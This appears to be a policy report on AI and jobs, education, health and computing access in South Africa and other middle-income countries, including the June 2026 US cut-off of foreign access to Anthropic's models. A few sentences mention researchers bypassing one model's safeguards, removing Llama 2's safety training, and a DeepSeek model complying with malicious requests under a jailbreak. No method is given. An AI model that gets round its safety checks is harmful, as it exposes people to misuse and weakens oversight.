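The best-known evidence from a developing country comes from India, where states amended the national law on industrial disputes in different directions. Besley and Burgess (2004) estimated that employment in West Bengal's registered factories would have been 23% higher in 1990 without the state's pro-worker amendments. Across India, such amendments were also associated with more output from unregistered factories, which is consistent with the fear that strict rules push firms into informality. The economist Aditya Bhattacharjea disputes how Besley and Burgess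 classified the amendments. Many of the amendments also concerned strikes and other disputes, so the estimate is weak evidence about the effects of a 60-day consultation.

Fear of the law can discourage hiring too. In a randomised trial, Bertrand and Crépon (2021) gave small and medium-sized South African firms clear information about labour law. Employment at these firms rose by about 12% relative to the control group. If managers overestimate what the law requires, even a modest AI duty may deter them from hiring. A two-page guide with a sample notice would cost almost nothing and might prevent some of this lost hiring.

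### Retraining displaced workers

Retraining, the most popular answer to automation, has had modest effects on employment. McKenzie (2017) reviewed randomised trials of vocational training in developing countries and found that it raised employment by about 2.3 percentage points on average. At R20,000 per trainee, training 100 people would cost a government R2 million and get two or three more of them into work, at about R870,000 per additional person employed. Most of these programmes served unemployed young people, so experienced clerks might do better or worse.

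A much cheaper programme had a larger effect in Johannesburg. Carranza, Garlick, Orkin and Rankin (2022) tested jobseekers' skills and gave them certificates to show employers. Employment rose by about five percentage points, or 17%. The jobseekers had skills that employers couldn't see, as may a dismissed call-centre agent who is good with numbers. But certificates don't create vacancies, and some of those hired may have taken jobs that other applicants would have got.

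Under a labour code in force since November 2025, an Indian employer that retrenches a worker must contribute 15 days' wages to a reskilling fund, which passes the money to the worker. An inspector can check this payment far more easily than the quality of a retraining course. The same code made layoffs easier by raising from 100 to 300 workers the size at which a factory needs government permission.

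South Africa's larger employers already pay 1% of their payroll as a skills levy. The government could reserve part of that for people whose jobs AI has replaced, so it wouldn't need a new fund.

### South Africa's youth employment incentive

The Employment Tax Incentive has subsidised young workers since January 2014. An employer can reduce its tax payments by up to R1,500 a month in a worker's first year and R750 in the second. The worker must generally be aged 18 to 29 and earn less than R7,500 a month.

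Ranchhod and Finn compared young people with slightly older workers before and after the scheme began, and found that in its first six months it had no significant effect on young people's chances of having a job. Ebrahim, Leibbrandt and Ranchhod (2017) used tax records and found more favourable results, mainly for smaller firms. The two results are compatible, since growth at a few thousand small firms could be too small to show up in a national survey.

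The scheme's value depends on how many jobs would have existed without it. If a firm claims R1,500 a month for 100 workers, the state gives up R1.8 million a year. If the firm would have hired 90 of them anyway, each of the 10 extra jobs costs the state R180,000 a year, three times the annual wage of someone earning R5,000 a month.

An earlier South African trial had better results. Levinsohn and colleagues (2014) gave young people vouchers that let an employer claim back part of their wages. A year later, those with vouchers were about seven percentage points more likely to be in paid work, and the effect lasted after the vouchers expired. Few employers claimed the money, so the vouchers may have worked by giving young people the confidence to look for work.

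Groh and colleagues found that a similar voucher in Jordan raised employment among female college graduates by 38 percentage points while it was valid, but the effect had almost disappeared a few months after the voucher expired. Subsidies seem most promising where a first job teaches skills that the next employer will value.

The youth wage subsidy could keep entry-level jobs open while firms decide how to use AI. But AI also makes the subsidy easier to waste, because R1,500 a month will not save a job that software can do for R200. The government could pay firms more for a net increase in young staff than for each young person on the payroll. Firms that replaced beginners with AI would receive less, and the rule would not need a definition of automation.

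### Standards for data labelling

Labellers may spend hours reading descriptions of abuse so that a model learns to avoid them. In 2023 *Time* magazine reported that Kenyans who did this work for OpenAI through the contractor Sama took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. A basic standard could require a written contract, pay for tests and waiting time, limits on disturbing material, and counselling that continues after the job ends.

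Inspectors can visit a contractor's office but not the home of a freelancer who labels images. Otiato wants the legal definition of a worker to include gig workers and people in AI supply chains. Many of these workers are managed by algorithms and are not told how the algorithms set their pay.

The foreign client usually sets the price and the deadlines, so holding it partly liable may do more than inspections to protect workers. In 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal let former content moderators sue Meta in Kenya, although an outsourcing firm had employed them. Such liability could lead clients to take their contracts elsewhere, and governments that want outsourcing jobs know this. Kipruto reports in *How a new bill could deny gig workers employee protections* that Kenyan gig workers asked the government to amend three clauses of a 2024 business bill because the clauses favoured foreign investors.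 A common standard for Kenya, Uganda and other countries in the region would make it harder for clients to pressure one country by threatening to move work to another.

### Slowing automation or sharing the gains

The economists Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi give a reason to slow automation even if a government cares only about efficiency. Firms ignore the harm to displaced workers who have no savings, can't borrow and take years to find other work. If firms automated more gradually, some workers could retire or move first. This argument is especially strong in South Africa, where displaced workers have few other jobs available.

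Taxes may also encourage too much automation. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) estimated that the United States taxed labour at over 25% but software and equipment at about 5%. A country could start by ending tax breaks for technology that replaces workers. South Korea reduced its tax deduction for automation equipment in 2017. The press called this the world's first robot tax, although companies still received a deduction.

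A levy on AI itself is harder to design. The revenue service would have to decide whether tools such as spreadsheets, spam filters and translation software replace workers. Exporters could lose business. If South Africa taxed AI in call centres, a British insurer could automate its calls in London instead, and the remaining agents in Durban would lose their jobs. A levy could also delay the use of AI tools in clinics that can't find enough staff.

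People who favour taxing and sharing the gains accept that some jobs will go. In an invented example, a firm replaces 20 clerks who earn R120,000 a year with software that costs R900,000, saving R1.5 million. If the whole saving becomes taxable profit, South Africa's 27% corporate tax brings in R405,000, while the clerks would have paid less than R100,000 in income tax in total. The R405,000 would pay the state's grant for unemployed adults, which was R370 a month in early 2026, to about 90 people for a year.

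That grant is less than 4% of a clerk's wage, so sharing the gains this way would not replace the lost income. Much of the R900,000 would also go abroad, where South Africa could tax little of the developer's profit. Value-added tax on foreign digital services recovers some of the money without singling out AI and is less likely to provoke a trade dispute than a special tax on American developers.

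Brazil is also considering shorter working hours as a way to share gains. In a speech in the Senado Federal's records, Paim linked the risk of mass replacement by machines to the case for a shorter week at full pay. In 2026 the Chamber of Deputies voted 461 to 19 to cut the maximum week from 44 to 40 hours without reducing pay, and the proposal went to the Senate, Itabira Online reported. A firm that needs the same hours would have to hire ten more people for every 100 it employs. But each hour of work would also cost 10% more, which would give the firm a reason to buy software instead.

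The safer combination for South Africa is to slow individual layoffs through the retrenchment procedure and share the gains from AI through ordinary taxes. The procedure's sixty days give a call-centre agent some time to look for work without stopping the firm from adopting AI. A general levy would put more jobs at risk, and the government doesn't yet know how many jobs AI has replaced.

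## Securing access to models, computing power and investment

People in middle-income countries can benefit from AI only if they can use good models, and foreign companies usually supply both the models and the computers that run them. A foreign government can cut off access, as the United States did in June 2026. Backup systems and data centres are expensive, so a government first needs to know which uses of AI are worth protecting.

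### AI tutoring in Nigeria and Sierra Leone

Some of the best evidence from a school system short of teachers comes from Benin City, Nigeria, where De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues ran a randomised trial for the World Bank in nine public schools (*From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, 2025). Students of about 15 attended up to twelve 90-minute sessions after school over six weeks. They worked in pairs with Microsoft's Copilot, which then ran on GPT-4. Teachers kept the students on task and supplied opening prompts that told the chatbot to act as a tutor instead of just giving answers.

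Students offered a place scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on a final test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI. The gain in English alone was about 0.24 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to about the 59th percentile. Those offered a place also did better on the school's own English exam, which covered the whole year's work.

De Simone and colleagues equate the gain with 1.5 to 2 years of ordinary schooling. This looks large partly because students in such schools usually learn so little in a year. The control group had no extra sessions, so some of the gain may come from up to 18 more hours of supervised English. Only 422 of the 657 students offered a place took the final test, compared with 337 of the 671 in the control group. The effect stayed positive when the researchers adjusted for the missing students, but it fell by half when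 they left out the largest school.

A trial in Sierra Leone avoided the problem of extra teaching time by replacing ordinary mathematics lessons with AI sessions. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a gain of 0.26 standard deviations among 1,763 students after about eight weeks, though the true effect could plausibly be from 0.03 to 0.49. Google was testing its own product, although an outside organisation wrote and ran the tests. In both countries the stronger students gained more, so AI tutoring could widen gaps within a class.

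The Sierra Leone students used Gemini 2.5 Pro and then 3.0 Pro, which are much more capable than GPT-4, yet the gains were similar. The trials differ too much for a strict comparison, but a better model doesn't seem to guarantee more learning. How students use the model matters too. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), some of 211 American undergraduates had access to ordinary chatbots while they studied a new topic. Those with access still scored higher a week later, without AI. The gains lasted among those who had asked for explanations and faded among the few who had let AI write their essays. Students chose how to use the chatbots, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

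Current models write better essays than GPT-4 did, which makes it more tempting for students to let the model do their work. An education ministry that wants to reproduce the Nigerian results should therefore spend on teacher training, good prompts and reliable computers before paying extra for the newest model.

### AI advice for clinicians in Kenya

Penda Health, a network of private clinics in Nairobi, uses a tool called AI Consult that reads a clinician's notes during a visit and warns of possible mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (Korom et al., 2025) studied the tool in routine care. Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully* reports 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors across nearly 40,000 visits. Several of the researchers worked for Penda, which published the findings with OpenAI, whose model the tool uses.

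*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a later randomised trial that measured whether patients got better. The trial assigned 103 clinical officers, who treat patients after a three-year diploma, to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients in 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate favoured the tool, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The tool may still have a small benefit, though a large one is unlikely.

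Experts judged that the tool improved the clinicians' records, diagnoses and treatment plans. It cost about $0.04 per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about $0.15 per patient. Most clinic patients recover anyway, so better plans can make little difference to the measured results.

Clinicians also ignored much of the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which the tool had issued its most serious warning. They rated 92% of the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate and about 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed it fully in only 20% of cases and partly in another 57%.

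The trial used GPT-4o. A current model would probably make fewer mistakes, but that won't help patients whose clinicians dismiss its warnings. The results may also differ outside Penda, which already audits its clinicians' work. A rural public clinic with weaker care has more to gain but may lack reliable power and internet. South Africa's health department could repeat the trial in a few public clinics with a current model before buying a system for the whole country.

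### Rules that help or block the gains

Small firms, exporters, schools and clinics could all benefit, though struggling business owners did worse with AI in the earlier Kenyan trial of business advice. Rules on the same subject can help or harm, depending on their details.

| Source of gains | A rule that would help | A rule that would get in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Tutoring | Clear limits on what suppliers do with pupils' data | A ban on chatbots in all lessons |
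| Clinics | A clinician makes the final decision and may use AI advice | Full new approval for every minor model update |
| Small firms | Short standard forms that a five-person company can complete | Records of training data for models the firm didn't train |
| Exports | Data protection that foreign customers' regulators accept | A requirement to keep all data in the country |

Fairly strict data protection rules can benefit exporters. The EU lets companies send personal data freely to countries whose protection it considers adequate, and Argentina has had this status since 2003. A software firm in Buenos Aires can therefore handle European customers' records without the special contract terms that a firm in Cape Town needs.

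Brazil's AI bill could protect creators at the expense of small local developers. Commercial developers would have to get permission from rights holders and pay them before training on their work, according to The Rio Times' *Brazil A.I. Copyright Law Could Deter Investment, Critics Warn*. The EU allows such training unless the rights holder objects. Musicians and other creators want enforceable payment, while the software industry warns that companies will train their models abroad and sell the finished products in Brazil. A foreign developer could do that easily, but a small Brazilian company building a Portuguese-language model might not be able to. An exemption or a low fixed fee for small developers would reduce that disadvantage.

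### What happened to users abroad in June 2026

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they lived. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans.

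The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. Anthropic found that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but if it was right, the order did very little to limit what attackers could do.

Foreign customers lost both models for nearly three weeks. Anthropic said on the first day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), that they could still use its older models. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) quotes politicians in several countries who called for less dependence on American AI. The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5. Nolan does not identify a hospital service that stopped. Few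 organisations could have come to rely on a model within three days of its release, so a cut-off a year after release would do far more damage.

American organisations regained access first. Fatimah (2026), in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*, reported on June 27 that more than 100 companies and institutions would regain access to Mythos 5. Foreign governments, companies and consumers still didn't know then when they would get access, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, but Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for its international partners.

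The US government can restrict access to models again. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the commerce secretary reserved the right to reimpose the controls, and that OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. The next order may also affect foreigners more. In June, American customers lost access too and had reason to press for a quick end to the controls. If developers learn to verify nationality, they could keep serving Americans while foreign customers remain cut off. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* already advises companies to consider whether they need nationality checks.

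Links to China could also count against a customer. Semafor reported American concern that Anthropic had given Mythos to a partner too close to China, reportedly a South Korean telecoms company. Many African phone networks use equipment from China's Huawei, so their operators might face the same objection. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* questioned whether businesses in India, where Anthropic was expanding, would still trust a supplier whose best models could suddenly become unavailable.

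### Backups for a foreign model

Several safeguards would have kept a service running in June, but each has a different weakness.

| Safeguard | Would it have helped in June 2026? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| An older model from the same developer | Yes | A wider order could cover it too |
| A second American supplier | Yes | The same government can restrict both |
| A supplier in another country | Yes | Its model may be weaker, and its own government may intervene |
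| A continuity clause | Partly, by securing a warning, a refund or help with moving | The developer can't break US law to honour it |
| A downloaded open-weight model | Yes, if the buyer had suitable computers ready | The buyer must run, test and secure it |

Having several suppliers helps only if the buyer can switch between them. Prompts that work well with one model may fail with another, and a ministry's software may depend on one company's tools. Twice a year, staff should run the service on the backup supplier's model for a day and repeat the local-language tests on it.

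An open-weight model is the only one of these that nobody can withdraw once the buyer has downloaded it. The best open-weight models are also close to the best closed ones. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the leading one, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models. In October, Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Such a lag matters to a team defending a bank against attackers with the newest tools, but much less to a school, since the Nigerian students made their gains with GPT-4.

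A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs about a terabyte of memory to run, or eight high-end AI chips with 141 gigabytes each. A server like that costs several hundred thousand dollars. If a ministry rents one from an American cloud company instead, a US order might interrupt the service, even if the server is in Johannesburg. A much smaller model would be enough for many tasks. Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, told Nolan that Europe should develop smaller, more efficient models instead of trying to match American ones, and the advice suits South Africa even better.

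Open-weight models have their own safety problems. In 2023 researchers removed most of the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. Developers also can't monitor or correct copies that run on other people's computers. In 2025 the US government's AI testing centre found that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. The US government has an interest in making Chinese models look bad, and newer models may behave differently. A ministry should therefore run its own tests and add filters before the public uses such a model.

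How much to spend on a backup depends on how likely an interruption is and what it would cost. Suppose that losing a grants assistant costs an agency R200,000 a day in extra staff and delays (an invented figure). A 19-day cut-off like the one in June would then cost R3.8 million. If the chance of such a cut-off is also assumed to be 10% a year, the expected loss is R380,000 a year, and a backup that costs more than that isn't worth buying just to guard against cut-offs. Agencies could share one system to bring the price down.

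### What a data centre tax break buys

Governments often offer tax breaks to attract data centres, hoping for jobs and local computing power. Brazil created the Redata programme in September 2025 through a provisional measure, which lapses unless Congress passes it. Under its original terms, companies could buy servers and other equipment without paying several federal taxes. The government set aside R$5.2 billion (about $930 million) for the programme in its 2026 budget plan.

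Data centres employ few people after construction. Virginia has one of the world's largest concentrations of them, and in 2024 the state's legislative auditors reported that a typical data centre has about 50 full-time workers, roughly half of them contractors. Construction may employ about 1,500 people on site at its peak, but it usually takes only 12 to 18 months.

If Redata's first year brought Brazil 100 new data centres of that size, roughly half as many as the country already had, they would create 5,000 permanent jobs. Each job would cost R$1.04 million in forgone tax, nearly 50 years' pay at the 2026 minimum wage. If the programme brought only 20 centres, each job would cost R$5.2 million.

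This calculation overstates the programme's cost if the companies would otherwise have stayed away, because a government loses no tax on equipment that would never have arrived. It also leaves out jobs at suppliers and at firms that use the computing power. Still, few governments would choose data centres to reduce unemployment. The stronger case for them is cheaper, faster and more reliable computing for local companies and public services.

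A data centre that draws 100 megawatts at full capacity and averages 80% of that uses about 700 million kilowatt-hours a year. Redata's limit of 0.05 litres of water per kilowatt-hour would allow it 35 million litres a year. At 1.8 litres per kilowatt-hour, an often-quoted industry average, it would use nearly 1.3 billion litres a year, more than Cape Town uses in a day. Cooling systems that save water can use more electricity, so officials should negotiate limits on water and electricity use together.

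Electricity may be the harder constraint in a smaller economy. In 2024 Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced a $1 billion data centre in Kenya that would run on geothermal energy. The first phase was to use 100 megawatts, about 4% of the country's peak demand of roughly 2,400 megawatts. The eventual goal of 1,000 megawatts would be more than 40% of that peak. Unless the companies pay for new power stations and lines, households and factories could face higher bills or less reliable supply.

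To get Redata's tax break, companies had to use clean energy, offer at least 10% of the new capacity to the Brazilian market and spend 2% of the value of the tax-free equipment on research and development in Brazil. The conditions were slightly easier in poorer regions. A university could still be unable to afford any of the capacity on offer.

A government that gives a company a tax break to build a data centre could ask for computing time in return. Reserving 1% of a centre with 50,000 AI chips would give researchers and small firms 500 chips, or about 4.4 million chip-hours a year, worth about $8.8 million at $2 an hour. The agreement should reserve a share of whatever chips the centre currently runs, or the public will be left with old ones. It should also require the company to publish its power and water use, pay for its grid connection and return the tax break if it doesn't build what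 it promised.

### Do light rules attract investment?

Opponents of AI regulation often warn that investors will go elsewhere. The warning is most plausible for training, because a company can train a model in one country and sell it in another. The Brazilian software industry makes this argument about the bill's copyright clauses, saying they would undermine Redata and the government's planned R$23 billion in AI spending. The argument is reasonable, but The Rio Times cites no project that moved because of the bill.

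Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021) found that investment in young European technology companies fell relative to investment in their US counterparts after Europe's data protection law took effect. Janssen and colleagues (2022) estimated that the law led to the removal of about a third of the apps in Google's store and halved the number of new ones. A broad AI law could likewise hurt local start-ups, even if it barely affected large foreign investors.

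Data centres seem to depend more on power, customers and network connections than on regulation. Ireland is subject to European rules, yet data centres used 22% of its metered electricity in 2024. The grid operator stopped taking most new applications around Dublin in the early 2020s because power was running short. In South Africa, Microsoft and Amazon opened large data centres before the data protection law took full effect, and Microsoft announced another R5.4 billion of spending in 2025, well after the law was in force. We can't know whether they would have spent more without the law, but it didn't drive them out.

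Evidence on whether tax breaks attract investment is mixed. Virginia's auditors estimated in 2019 that 90% of the data centre investment that received the state's exemption would not have come without it. But companies can easily choose one American state over another, while a company that wants to provide fast service to customers in Johannesburg has fewer alternatives. James (2013), of the World Bank Group, collected surveys that asked investors in various industries whether they would have come without incentives. In Kenya 61% said they would have, in Jordan 70% and in Tunisia 58%, so these governments had given up revenue to attract many companies that were coming anyway.

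Investors care about how predictable regulation is, as well as how strict it is. In a World Bank survey of 754 executives at multinationals in developing countries, published in 2017, political stability and a business-friendly legal environment ranked above low taxes. A company planning to run a data centre for 15 years may prefer a moderately strict rule that stays the same to a light one that the next minister might replace. South Africa's withdrawn AI policy and missed deadlines may therefore worry investors more than a short law requiring banks and employers to explain automated decisions. Speeding up grid connections would probably attract more data centres than dropping such a law.
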